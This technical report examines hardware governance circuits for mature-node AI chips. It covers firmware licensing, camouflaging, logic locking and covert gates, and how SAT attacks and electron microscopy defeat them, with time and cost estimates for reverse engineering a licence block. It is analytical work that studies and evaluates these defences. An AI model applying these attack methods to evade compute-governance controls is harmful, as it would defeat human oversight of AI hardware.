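1. At start-up, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. It also compares the firmware's version with a minimum version number stored on the chip, and refuses to run anything older.
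2. The firmware checks the regulator's signature on the licence, using a public key that is part of the firmware.
3. It checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher number than any licence used before.
4. It permanently records the licence number and adds the permitted cycles to an allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, it halts the chip until it gets another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which is about eight days on a chip running at 1.5 GHz. The chip could keep the permanent record in a row of fuses, blowing one for each licence, but Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. With 100 spare bits, a chip that has to last five years could use one licence every 18 days.

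A netlist of such a chip would include the processor that runs the firmware, the fuses, and the wires that can halt the chip. It would not include steps 2 to 5, because those are instructions in a file. Two chips with identical netlists could behave differently if only one has the licensing update, and the manufacturer could change the rules after an analyst finishes the netlist.

A signature prevents people from changing firmware but not from reading it. If the manufacturer publishes updates unencrypted, an attacker can study them with ordinary software tools without opening a chip. If the updates are encrypted, the attacker needs the decryption key. A manufacturer that sends everyone the same encrypted file would usually put the same key in every chip, so extracting it from one chip would expose the firmware of all of them.

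Inspectors have a harder problem, because they need to know what a particular chip is running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that auditors may find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to verify than a processor built for the purpose. Attestation could help, since the chip could sign a report of its minimum firmware version, but inspectors would then have to trust that nobody has copied the chip's private key.

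Firmware can also have class breaks. If one signed version has a serious flaw, an owner can keep running that version on every chip whose minimum version number still allows it. The manufacturer can release a fix and raise the minimum, which it can't do for a mistake in the masks. But an owner who wants to avoid licensing has no reason to install the fix, so Petrie suggests making updates a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips.

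## Circuit designs meant to resist reading

A designer can also try to hide the logic, so that even an analyst with good images recovers an incomplete or incorrect netlist. Hiding critical components is a common defence in smart cards and other security chips, according to Hoffmann and Paar (2020). Some methods disguise single gates or wires. Others make the circuit depend on a stored key, or make a whole module look like a different one.

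### Look-alike gates and wires

Camouflaging means drawing circuit elements so that an image doesn't reveal their function. The best-known version uses dummy contacts. A real contact is a metal plug that joins a transistor to the wiring above it, while a dummy contains a thin film of insulation that stops it from conducting. The designer draws a cell with more contacts than it needs and decides which ones are real. Depending on that choice, the same-looking cell works as a NAND gate, a NOR gate (which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0) or an XOR gate (which outputs 1 when its inputs differ).

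Such a cell is large because it must contain the transistors for every function it might have. *Covert Gates* (Shakya, Shen and colleagues, 2019) cites figures of 4 times the area, 5.5 times the power and 1.6 times the delay of an ordinary NAND gate.

Other designs hide the difference in the doping, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. Doping can change the voltage at which a transistor switches on without changing the transistor's shape. Shakya and colleagues cite a NAND gate of this kind that takes up 7.3 times the area and is 6.6 times slower. *Threshold-Dependent Camouflaged Cells to Secure Circuits Against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2016) reports a version with less overhead, which added about 70% to delay and 30% to power when it replaced 40% of the gates in a test circuit. According to the same paper, an attacker might still tell the cells apart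 by how fast they etch, or by their power use and delay. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) warns that an SEM may also eventually reveal such cells, because it can detect differences in electrical potential on the surface.

Designers can disguise the wiring too. One proposal makes the real vias from magnesium and the dummy ones from magnesium oxide. Magnesium oxidizes when the analyst exposes it to air, so both should end up looking the same. Shakya and colleagues note that the proposal included no images to confirm this, and that magnesium wiring may not be reliable.

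Layouts also contain filler cells, which close the gaps between gates and perform no logic. A designer can replace some of them with decoy gates. This is cheap, but a reverse engineer's software can delete any gate whose output never reaches the rest of the circuit, so the decoys need camouflaged connections to be convincing.

### Why counting candidates is misleading

If each camouflaged cell could have any of three functions, a circuit with *n* such cells has 3<sup>*n*</sup> candidate netlists, or about 3.5 billion for 20 cells and 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> for 100. Camouflaging is much weaker than these numbers suggest, because an analyst with a working chip can rule out many candidates at once.

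An analyst can use two tests to identify a single cell that might be an XOR, NAND or NOR gate. If both inputs are 0, only an XOR gate outputs 0. If one input is 0 and the other is 1, only a NOR gate outputs 0. If the analyst could test 100 such cells separately, 200 tests would be enough.

Usually, though, cells feed into one another and the analyst sees only the combined result. Suppose one camouflaged cell has inputs *a* and *b*, and its output goes into another camouflaged cell together with a third input, *c*. There are nine candidates. With *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, they would output:

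| | Second cell is NAND | Second cell is NOR | Second cell is XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cell is NAND | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First cell is NOR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First cell is XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the real chip outputs 1, only two candidates are left. The analyst then sets *a* and *b* to 1 and *c* to 0, because one candidate outputs 1 for that input and the other outputs 0. Two tests are again enough to identify the correct candidate. If the first output had been 0, seven candidates would have been left and the analyst would have needed more tests.

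### The SAT attack

Nobody could choose these tests by hand for a large circuit. *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015) gave the job to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula ("SAT" is short for satisfiability). In principle, the attack works like this:

1. The analyst replaces each unclear cell in the netlist with all its possible functions and a switch that selects one of them.
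2. The solver looks for an input on which two settings of the switches would give different outputs.
3. The analyst applies that input to a working chip and records the output.
4. The solver rules out every setting that disagrees with the chip.
5. The analyst repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solver finds no more such inputs. All the remaining settings then behave identically, so any of them will do.

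The solver doesn't have to list the candidates. In one test by Shakya and colleagues, a circuit of 3,512 gates appears to have had 53 camouflaged cells, which would give about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> candidates. The attack needed 27 inputs and took four seconds.

Designers previously chose to camouflage cells that interfered with each other's tests, which seemed to make the attacker's work grow exponentially. *Design-for-Trust Techniques*, a page from an NYU Abu Dhabi laboratory that works on camouflaging, now states that this and all other selection methods are vulnerable to the SAT attack.

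Designers can also camouflage nearly everything. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020) disguised the wiring across whole layouts, and the attack resolved none of them in 48 hours. Further seven-day attempts made no progress either. This is encouraging for designers, but a better solver might still succeed.

The attack also needs good access to the hidden logic. Analysts usually get it through the scan chain, a test feature that links the flip-flops so that engineers can load and read their values. A designer could disable the scan chain on finished chips, but *Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access* (El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara, 2017) presents an attack that doesn't need it. A licence circuit would probably still be hard to attack without scan access, because its outputs reveal little. SAT solvers also tend to struggle with multiplication, which makes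 up much of a signature check.

### Logic locking

Logic locking adds gates that make a circuit work correctly only with a secret key. For example, the designer can put an XOR gate on a wire and connect its other input to one bit of the key. If the bit is 0, the signal passes through unchanged, and if it is 1, the signal flips. The designer adjusts the surrounding logic so that only the right key gives the right results, then loads the key into each chip after manufacturing. The key stays in the chip and the owner never has to renew it, which makes logic locking different from licensing.

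Camouflaging can't hide anything from the foundry, which has to know what it is building. Locking is meant to hide the design from the foundry too, because the foundry never gets the key. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (Tan, Karri and colleagues, 2020) lists locking as the only one of five common techniques meant to prevent copying at every stage from the foundry to the end user.

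The SAT attack also broke the early locking schemes, because it can treat the unknown key bits as switches. Designers responded with schemes such as SARLock, in which each wrong key causes an error on very few inputs. One test might therefore rule out only one key, in which case finding a 64-bit key would take up to 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> tests.

But a wrong key that causes so few errors is nearly as good as the right one. The AppSAT attack stops when the error rate is low enough, and the resulting netlist is adequate for understanding the circuit. Another attack, Double DIP, gets more information from each test and can break SARLock, according to *Cute-Lock* (2025). The added logic also tends to stand out in the netlist, and some attacks use these traces to extract the key without running a working chip, according to *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic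 Logic Locking* (2026).

*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns that "SAT-resistant" does not mean secure. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) tested several leading schemes and found that existing attacks broke them with little computing effort. It predicts the same for any scheme that doesn't rest on proven cryptography. Its own scheme, SOHNI, uses cryptography, and the SAT and structural attacks did not find its key.

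A mathematical proof of security would be better evidence than surviving a list of attacks. Galois' *Reverse Engineer THIS! Towards Provable Cryptographic Protection for Circuit IP* describes a proof from 2022, after researchers had shown the many schemes of 2008 to 2021 to be vulnerable. However, the proof covers only circuits with a single output and no memory, and a licence circuit has a lot of memory. Under the proof's definition, an attack also succeeds only if it recovers the circuit's behaviour on every possible input, though an attacker could learn plenty from an almost complete description.

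The schemes are also hard to compare with each other. Tan and colleagues found that researchers mostly tested them on circuits of 6 to 3,000 gates, with different key sizes and with time limits ranging from seconds to days. *LockForge* (2025) adds that most schemes have no reference implementation for outsiders to test.

Locking has a more basic weakness against an analyst with a microscope. The correct key normally depends on the design, so every chip of that design uses the same one. Reading the key from one chip's fuses or antifuses would unlock the netlist for all of them.

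### Covert gates

With ordinary camouflaging, the analyst can usually see which cells are camouflaged. Shakya and colleagues designed covert gates to look like normal ones, so the analyst has to suspect every gate with two or more inputs.

Some designs resist reading by using transistors that are always on or always off. Each input of a two-input NOR gate controls one transistor that helps pull the output up to 1 and another that can pull it down to 0. If an input's pull-up transistor is always on and its pull-down transistor is always off, that input has no effect, and the gate simply inverts the other input. In an image, it still looks like a two-input NOR gate, so an analyst gets a netlist that looks complete but contains false connections.

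Shakya and colleagues compared covert gates with ordinary camouflaging in 5% of the eligible gates, and stopped each attack after 12 hours:

| Circuit size (gates) | Time to break ordinary camouflaging | Time to break covert gates |
|---|---|---|
| 880 | 0.6 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| 2,307 | 3.6 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| 3,512 | 4.1 seconds | Not broken |
| 11,839 | 64 minutes | Not broken |
| 13,758 | Not broken | Not broken |

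(The 4.3-hour result came from one of two ways of setting up the problem. The other failed. Covert gates in two further circuits, of 1,193 and 1,669 gates, survived both.)

In another test, standard chip-testing software analyzed a circuit of about 85,000 gates, looking for inputs that would show whether a particular pin on each two-input NAND gate was real. It found such an input for only 7 of 4,194 gates.

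Small numbers of covert gates have little effect on a circuit's area or power use. In simulations at 90 nm, converting a fifth of the inverters added less than 1% to the area and changed power use by less than 2%. Delay rose by 0 to 30%, depending on whether the covert gates were on the slowest path. Converting about half the gates in one circuit added 19% to the area and 53% to the delay.

The evidence that covert gates are invisible is weaker. The team made transistors with channels from 90 nm to 20 micrometres long, and its SEM images showed no difference between the modified and normal ones. But the contacts were simplified gold structures at least 100 nm wide, wider than those on a 28 nm chip, and the team had not yet built a complete covert gate.

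An analyst could also use a better microscope. Shakya and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that nobody could examine every gate on a modern chip this way. But someone who has already found one of Petrie's security blocks has only about 9,000 gates to examine. One laboratory quoted $3,000 per slice for transmission electron microscopy, so a separate slice for each gate would cost about $27 million. The total could be much lower, because one slice can cut through many gates in a row. If every copy of the block has the same covert gates, the analyst has to do this only once.

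### Layouts that imitate another circuit

Since 2025, a group at the University of Florida has combined covert gates with machine learning to make a whole module resemble a different one. A security circuit might look like a memory controller, for example, so an analyst might ignore it.

Fan, Koblah and Forte (2025), in *Designing with Deception*, trained a neural network to blend a circuit that had the function they wanted with one that had the appearance they wanted. They then used covert gates to correct the function and improve the resemblance. Fan, Rushevich and colleagues (December 2025), in *Scalable IP Mimicry*, extended the idea to much larger circuits with two other methods. One matches the circuits gate by gate, and the other trains a network to build both out of NAND gates. *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging* (Fan,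 Koblah and Forte, 2026) applied the blending and matching methods to cipher substitution tables.

| Method | Size or type of circuit | Area | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending, August 2025 | 53–166 nodes | 1.08–1.40× | 1.04–1.37× | 1.00–1.21× |
| Matching, December 2025 | 13–45,740 nodes | 1.28–2.92× | 1.27–4.33× | 1.00–1.63× |
| NAND gates only, December 2025 | 13–45,740 nodes | 1.05–1.59× | 1.07–1.54× | 1.00× |
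| Blending and matching, March 2026 | Cipher tables | 1.02–1.14× | 1.02–1.25× | Not reported |

The December figures are rough estimates based on the number of gates and wires and the length of the longest path. The March figures compare each disguised circuit with the decoy it imitates, so the true overhead is far higher than 14% if the decoy is much larger than the original. For example, the AES cipher's table is much larger than that of the lightweight cipher PRESENT.

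Only one of the seven circuits made with the NAND method gave the right output every time. The others were right as little as 93.2% of the time, and a signature checker with that error rate would be useless. The method also needed more than ten times the area for cipher tables.

In the August 2025 tests, the SAT attack broke four of eight disguised circuits, taking from under three minutes to just under three hours. The other four runs hit the 24-hour limit or ran out of memory. It took less than a second to break locked circuits with about the same area overhead. In the December tests, the attack broke none of the circuits with more than 300 nodes.

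The group also tested its disguises against a graph neural network that classifies gates. In August, the network still detected the real function better than the decoy in 16 of 20 cases. The March disguises were far more convincing, and the network almost never detected the real cipher. An analyst relying on such software could easily overlook the circuit. None of these tests used the newer AI agents.

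The March paper claims that hiding which cipher a chip uses also helps protect its key. Attackers can sometimes work out a key from the chip's power consumption, but they need to know the cipher. An attack that assumed the wrong cipher had made little progress after 32,000 measurements, while one that assumed the right cipher nearly recovered the key. The protection therefore lasts only until the attacker tries the right cipher. It would not help Petrie's main design, which has no secret key.

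### What the experts said about countermeasures

Hepp and colleagues asked specialists about countermeasures when they built the CRESS score. They held 21 interviews, including one with each author, and could use 19 for most questions. Countermeasures built into the design, such as camouflaging and locking, averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods for detecting tampering averaged 0.48, and measures such as restricting access to design files averaged 0.45. The differences were not significant.

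Some of the three may still work better than others. The interviewers asked people to sort the measures by how difficult they were to implement, and 19 answers could easily be too few to show a real difference. Hepp and colleagues count only whether a countermeasure exists, and in their formula it lowers the severity of an attack by at most about 1.6 points out of 10. Using covert gates instead of an older kind of camouflage therefore doesn't improve a design's CRESS score.

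### Building these defences and inspecting them

A mature-node foundry could probably build most of these defences with its existing equipment. The table lists what each would require and what an inspector with the original design still could not confirm from ordinary SEM images.

| Defence | What the foundry has to add | What the inspector can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy contacts | An insulating film in selected contacts | Which contacts conduct |
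| Threshold-voltage cells | Often nothing, since many processes already offer several threshold voltages | The function of each cell |
| Covert gates | Three extra masks | Which inputs are real |
| Magnesium vias | A new wiring material | Which vias conduct |
| Decoy gates with ordinary wiring | Nothing | Nothing, if the decoys are in the design files |
| Logic locking | Nothing, if the process offers memory for the key | What the circuit does with the key in a given chip |

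Threshold-voltage cells have the best record in fabricated chips, including a working 65 nm prototype, but their overhead makes them practical only for a small part of a chip. Covert gates would use much less area and power, but a foundry would have to change a tested process to make them, which it would probably do only for a large customer. Locking and decoys are the easiest to build, but they are also among the easiest to defeat.

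All defences that rely on invisible differences make honest inspection harder. Hepp and colleagues describe a hardware Trojan that changes only the doping, which SEM images don't show. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) found that ordinary cell libraries already contain different cells that look the same in inspectors' images, which creates some opportunities for such changes. Covert gates would add many more. A dishonest foundry could swap a real input for a dummy one, perhaps disconnecting the allowance counter from the logic it controls, and the chip would still match the design in every image.

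The designer could give inspectors a list of the covert gates, but the inspectors would need electrical tests or a more sensitive microscope to check it. An attacker with the same microscope could find the covert gates without the list.

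## How long a mature-node AI chip would take to read

Nobody has published a start-to-finish time for reverse engineering a large 28 nm AI chip. But laboratories have reported how long parts of the work took on other chips, and one microscope maker publishes its imaging speed. These figures are enough for a rough estimate, and readers can substitute their own assumptions.

### Times on record

*Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) reports that researchers at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge reverse engineered Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks. They usually needed about six copies of a chip to read it correctly. Intel introduced the 80386 in 1985 with about 275,000 transistors, as many as seven or eight of Petrie's security blocks contain. Its features were more than a micrometre wide, so dust and uneven delayering probably mattered much less than they do at 28 nm. The Cavendish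 system produced layouts and circuit diagrams, and the two weeks probably did not include working out how the processor functioned.

*On the Impact of Automating the IC Analysis Process* (Thomas and Nedospasov, 2015) gives times for analyzing a secure microcontroller, a type of chip common in smart cards, but does not disclose the chip's process node.

- Preparing the layers, imaging them and checking the extracted features takes about two weeks.
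- Their software identified 22,000 gates within one week.
- Tracing the path from the flash memory to the processor's instruction registers took about a day. They put the usual time for this at a month or more.
- Finding the paths from the other memories took about two days.
- They did not fully study the encryption circuits, but guessed that this would take no more than a month.

Thomas and Nedospasov say that automation cut the study from several months to a few days. Those few days can only cover the analysis, because the laboratory work alone takes longer. They used their own professional software, based on about ten years of development, so a newcomer could not expect the same speed.

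A newer study gives imaging times for chips down to 28 nm. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, imaged one layer of four chips to compare them with their design files:

| Process node | Area imaged | Time for one layer | Hours per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 16 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 12 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 50 |
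| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 37 |

The comparison software needed another two to five hours per chip. At the 28 nm rate, one layer of a 3 cm² die would take about 15 months to read.

In *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis*, Courbon (2019) imaged one layer of an entire 45 nm die, 9.3 by 10.4 millimetres, in 8.5 hours. Per square millimetre, that is more than 400 times as fast as the 28 nm scan. The pixels were about 65 nm wide, small enough to recognize the outlines of cells but too large to trace fine wires.

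Imaging time also depends on how long the beam spends on each pixel. *Trojan Scanner* (Asadi, 2021) lists imaging times for one layer of a 130 nm chip that is 1.5 millimetres on a side. With pixels about 10 nm wide, the scan takes a little over nine hours at one microsecond per pixel and 31 days at 100 microseconds. An imaging time is therefore hard to interpret without the pixel size and the time per pixel.

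### Imaging a 3 cm² die

Suppose the AI chip is a 28 nm die of 3 square centimetres, about half the size of a K80 die, and the laboratory needs 20 layer images to cover the transistors, wires and vias.

The fastest microscope for this job scans with many electron beams at once. In ZEISS's *Speed revolution*, the manufacturer gives about six hours per square centimetre for its 91-beam model, with pixels 3.5 nm wide. Halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels, so the total time is:

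hours = layers × area in cm² × 6 × (3.5 ÷ pixel width in nm)²

Reading 20 layers of 3 square centimetres each at 3.5 nm would take 360 hours, or 15 days without a break. At ZEISS's data rate of 1.5 terabytes an hour, the images would take up 540 terabytes, which would need 23 hard drives of 24 terabytes each.

ZEISS's figures are consistent with each other. A square centimetre contains about 8.2 trillion pixels of that size, or 8.2 terabytes at one byte per pixel. At the stated rate, the microscope would collect 9 terabytes in six hours, which leaves about 10% for overlap between images. But each beam would spend only a quarter of a microsecond on each pixel. If the images were too noisy and the laboratory had to scan at a quarter of the speed, the 15 days would become two months. The microscope detects secondary electrons, but analysts usually prefer backscattered electrons for metal layers.

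There is little public evidence about how well multi-beam electron microscopes work for reverse engineering. *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* (2019) mentions only preliminary tests of processing their images. The RAVEN programme has also used a multi-beam microscope on a 10 nm chip. *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering* (Botero, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) says that these microscopes were not widely available and cost several times as much as standard ones. It also warns that they could produce petabytes of data in a day, but ZEISS's 91-beam model would produce about 36 terabytes, which a well-equipped laboratory can handle.

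Courbon's scan provides a measured speed for an ordinary single-beam microscope. The table scales this speed by area and pixel size and compares the result with the ZEISS machine.

| What the laboratory images | Beams | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole die, 20 layers, 3.5 nm pixels | 91 | 15 days | 540 TB |
| Whole die, 20 layers, 5 nm pixels | 91 | 7 days | 265 TB |
| Whole die, 5 nm pixels for the ten lower layers and 20 nm for the ten upper ones | 91 | 4 days | 140 TB |
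| Whole die, 20 layers, 5 nm pixels | 1 | 10 years | 265 TB |
| A region of 2 mm², 20 layers, 5 nm pixels | 1 | 25 days | 2 TB |
| Whole die, one layer, 40 nm pixels | 1 | 3 days | 0.2 TB |

By James's rule of thumb, 5 nm pixels are small enough for the finest wires on a 28 nm chip. The upper layers have wider wires, so the laboratory can use larger pixels there.

An ordinary single-beam microscope can image a small region of the die within a month, but imaging the whole die is impractical unless the laboratory has many of these microscopes.

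### Reading only part of the chip

To choose a region, the analyst can start with a quick survey like Courbon's. Courbon removed everything above the transistors in one step, which took less than 40 minutes and cost a few dollars per chip. The doped areas of silicon that remained showed the outline of each standard cell. Software then searched for repeated shapes and recorded their size, number and position.

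These patterns can suggest what an area does. For example, 32 large cells of the same shape close together may be a 32-bit register, and a cluster of cells that are rare elsewhere may be an encryption circuit. These are only guesses, because the layers that would show the cells' exact functions are gone. Courbon ran the pattern search on only 1/250 of the image and found the chip too complex to take the statistical analysis further.

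Cells at 28 nm are smaller, so a survey with similar detail would need pixels about 40 nm wide. Surveying a 3 cm² die this way takes about three days with one beam.

The survey would work well on a chip with many copies of the same governance circuit. If a thousand of Petrie's blocks were spread evenly across the chip, they would be roughly half a millimetre apart. An analyst who noticed a mixture of cells recurring at that spacing could pick a region of 2 square millimetres and expect to find six or seven copies in it. If the chip had only one copy, or its cells were scattered among other logic, the survey might miss it. The analyst would then have to extract several regions, each taking about as long as the first.

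### Spoiled samples and wrong connections

Sources differ widely on how many chips reverse engineering takes. The Cavendish researchers usually needed about six, while Asadi estimates that full reverse engineering takes 50 to 100 samples and months of work. Torrance and James, in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, describe how Chipworks, a firm that later merged with TechInsights, prepared a separate sample for each layer.

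Separate samples make sense because the risk of failure accumulates when every layer comes from the same chip. If a laboratory prepares all 20 layers from one chip and succeeds 95% of the time on each layer, it has only a 36% chance of getting through the whole chip. If it uses a fresh chip for each attempt at a layer, it needs about 21 chips. It would need about 50 chips at a success rate of 40% per layer and about 100 at 20%, which is the range Asadi gives.

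Lasers may make preparation faster. In *Rapid Chip Reverse Engineering Using Laser, FIB, and SEM*, Maniscalco, Choi and colleagues removed most of the material with a very short-pulsed laser and finished with an ion beam. They describe the laser as orders of magnitude faster than the ion beam alone, but their examples are small test areas, and keeping a whole die flat is harder.

After extraction, someone has to correct the netlist. Segmentation might leave between 320 and 2,500 wrong connections in one of Petrie's blocks, depending on how similar the manufacturing process is to ones the software has handled before. If each takes between two and ten minutes to find and fix, the work takes one person between 11 and 420 hours. Another way to catch mistakes is to annotate the chip twice and compare the results, as Torrance and James did with a 12,000-gate chip. This roughly doubles the labour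 of annotation.

Correcting the whole die by hand is infeasible. A 28 nm die of this size has around 3.7 billion transistors, about 100,000 times as many as one block. Even at the lower error rate, the netlist would contain about 33 million wrong connections. Correcting them at two minutes each would take 550 person-years. Much of an AI chip consists of memory and repeated arithmetic, which software could check more easily. But even if people had to correct only 2% of the die, the share that control logic takes up on Google's first TPU, the work would take 11 person-years.

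### A worked estimate

The estimate below is for one of Petrie's blocks on this 3 cm² die. It assumes that the chip has a thousand copies of the block and no camouflaged cells, and that a survey finds the copies before the analyst extracts a 2 mm² region. The commercial firm has one single-beam microscope and two people for the job. The state laboratory has a multi-beam microscope and ten people. Both already have trained staff, delayering equipment and extraction software.

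| Stage | Firm (weeks) | State laboratory (weeks) | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the package, plan the delayering, survey one layer | 2–3 | 1–2 | Survey time scaled from Courbon, the rest assumed |
| Find repeated groups of cells | 1–4 | 1–2 | Assumed |
| Prepare the remaining layers, including failed samples | 2–8 | 2–6 | Assumed |
| Image the region | 4–9 | 1 | Firm: Courbon's speed to Puschner and colleagues' 28 nm speed. State: ZEISS's speed plus handling time |
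| Extract the netlist | 1–4 | 1–2 | Low end from Thomas and Nedospasov, high end assumed |
| Correct the netlist | 1–10 | 1–2 | Error rates published, minutes per error assumed |
| Work out what the circuit does | 2–12 | 1–6 | Assumed, guided by the smart-card and iPhone studies |

Locating the circuit covers the first two stages, mapping it covers the first six, and understanding it covers all seven. The total for each job below therefore includes the jobs before it.

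| Job | Firm: time | Firm: cost | State laboratory: time | State laboratory: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | 3–7 weeks | $50,000–100,000 | 2–4 weeks | $130,000–250,000 |
| Mapping | 11–38 weeks | $220,000–710,000 | 7–15 weeks | $450,000–1 million |
| Understanding | 13–50 weeks | $250,000–860,000 | 8–21 weeks | $500,000–1.4 million |

The costs rest almost entirely on assumptions. They assume $6,000 per person per week, $1,000 per chip and, for the firm, $100 per hour of microscope time. Locating uses five chips, and the whole project uses 25 to 100. The costs exclude profit and buying equipment. Karadağ and colleagues put the cost of preparation and imaging equipment in the millions of dollars. A customer without a laboratory would pay for some of this through the firm's prices, but firms rarely publish them.

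The totals add up all the low figures or all the high ones, so the extremes are unlikely. If a delay in one stage doesn't make delays in the others more likely, the firm would probably finish in five to nine months. It could also save some time by imaging one layer while preparing the next. TechInsights says that full circuit extraction can take several months, which is consistent with the estimate for mapping but too vague to test it well.

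The state laboratory's main advantage is speed. It pays for more people and a better microscope, but its estimated time range for understanding the circuit is roughly half the firm's. A firm could match that speed by renting more microscopes and assigning more people.

### Which assumptions matter most

The estimate depends most on how much of the die the analyst has to read accurately. The 2 mm² region is 1/150 of the die. If the analyst had to extract the whole die, a multi-beam microscope could still image it in days or weeks, but correcting the extracted circuit would take even a large team years. This is why a quick survey helps so much, and why a repeated circuit is easier to read than one that appears once in an unknown place.

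Within the chosen region, the most uncertain stages are correcting the netlist and working out what the circuit does. Each could add about ten weeks to the firm's total. Correction time depends equally on the number of errors and the time to fix each one. Comparing several copies of the block would reduce the number of errors, so ten weeks may be too pessimistic for correction, but camouflaged cells would add work that the estimate leaves out.

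An inexperienced team would also take much longer. Torrance and James say that a modern delayering laboratory would have over a hundred recipes for different processes and materials. A new team would have to develop at least a few of its own, ruining chips in the process, and adapt or write extraction software. An extra one to three years seems plausible, though no source gives a figure. Hiring a specialist firm avoids most of this delay. A team could also rent equipment. Anderson and Kuhn noted in 1996 that attackers with small budgets could rent time on ion-beam machines that cost several million dollars.

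### The second chip in a family

If the same firm later examines a revised chip from the same maker and process, it can reuse a good deal of its work:

- The cross-section and delayering steps should need only small changes.
- The standard-cell library carries over. Thomas and Nedospasov put a typical library at 60 to 100 cells, which their analysts traced by hand.
- Software that has already trained on images from the process makes far fewer mistakes, perhaps 320 in a block instead of 2,500.
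- The firm knows what the circuit looked like last time and can concentrate on what has changed.

Courbon suggests this kind of comparison between generations and also imaged a 65 nm predecessor of the 45 nm chip.

Suppose the firm now needs one or two weeks to find the block, two or three to prepare the layers, and one or two to image a region a quarter the size. Extraction takes a week, correction one or two, and analysis one to three. The total is 7 to 13 weeks, compared with 13 to 50 the first time. These figures are also assumptions, and a new process or a completely redesigned circuit would remove much of the time saved.

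### How much time AI tools save

AI agents have already analyzed clean netlists of a few thousand gates in minutes or hours. If they become good enough to reduce correcting the netlist and understanding the circuit to a week each, the firm's total would fall from 13–50 weeks to 12–30, and the state laboratory's from 8–21 weeks to 8–15.

The low ends hardly change because they already assume that these stages go quickly. Most of the remaining time goes into preparing samples and running the microscope. For the firm, the laboratory stages alone take 8 to 20 weeks. AI might help there too, for example by spotting a bad image early or choosing better microscope settings, but it can't make an electron beam scan faster without making the image noisier.

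No one has yet published a test of these agents on a netlist recovered from images of a real 28 nm chip. If they resolve conflicting connections well, they could make a bigger difference to whole-die extraction, where correction by hand would take hundreds of years of work.

### Design time and service life

Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU, a 28 nm chip, in 15 months, which was unusually fast. Even at the slow end of the estimate, a firm would need less time than that to understand a governance circuit. A manufacturer that redesigned the circuit for each generation would therefore struggle to stay ahead of reverse engineers, especially since the second chip in a family might take them only 7 to 13 weeks.

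AI chips also stay in use for years. If a chip lasts five years, as Petrie assumes in one example, an analysis of 13 to 50 weeks would take 5% to 19% of its life. An analyst who got samples soon after launch would probably understand the circuit within the first year, leaving at least four years of use.

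## What a secret design protects, and what it does not

Most cryptographers advise against relying on the secrecy of a design, a question they have argued about since the nineteenth century. The designer of a mature-node governance circuit may still want to keep it secret, even if analysts can understand it within a year, because a few months' delay seems better than none.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

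The advice dates back to 1883, when Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field in *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal. The second is that the system must not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system", according to *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a short reference page.

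The army still has to keep the key secret. Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that the correspondents can change the key whenever they like. The secret should therefore be small and easy to replace, not a method or machine that thousands of people use.

Every chip a manufacturer sells contains a copy of its secret design, so an enemy can buy one instead of having to capture it. Someone who works out the design from one chip knows it for every chip that shares it. If the secret gets out, the manufacturer can't change the design of the chips it has already sold.

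Secrecy can also fail without the authority noticing. A state that has reverse engineered a licence circuit has strong reason to hide it, so the authority might go on trusting the design for years. The design can also leak without reverse engineering, because many people at the designer and the foundry handle the files. Petrie and Aarne discuss a scheme in which a chip can no longer decrypt its own firmware after someone tampers with it, but they point out that a single rogue employee could unlock every such chip by leaking the firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that thieves have already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips.

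### The secret cipher in the Mifare Classic

The Mifare Classic is a contactless card chip that Philips introduced in 1994 and its successor NXP kept selling. Public transport in London and the Netherlands used it, as did many office doors. By NXP's count, about 200 million cards were in use in 2008. The chip protected its messages with Crypto-1, a cipher the company kept secret.

Nohl, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, read this cipher from the silicon. They polished the chip down layer by layer and photographed it with an ordinary light microscope, which was sufficient because the chip's features were much larger than those of a 28 nm chip. Software found the copies of each type of gate. The team then looked for parts that the cipher ought to contain, such as a 48-bit register and a cluster of XOR gates, and traced the wires around them, so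 it didn't need the whole netlist.

The cipher turned out to be weak. A 48-bit key has about 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible values, and a machine that tests 100 billion keys a second would try them all in 47 minutes. The random number generator was also poor. The card used nonces, as Petrie's security block does, but there were only about 65,000 of them, and each depended only on how long the chip had been switched on. Someone who controlled the timing could therefore make the card repeat a nonce.

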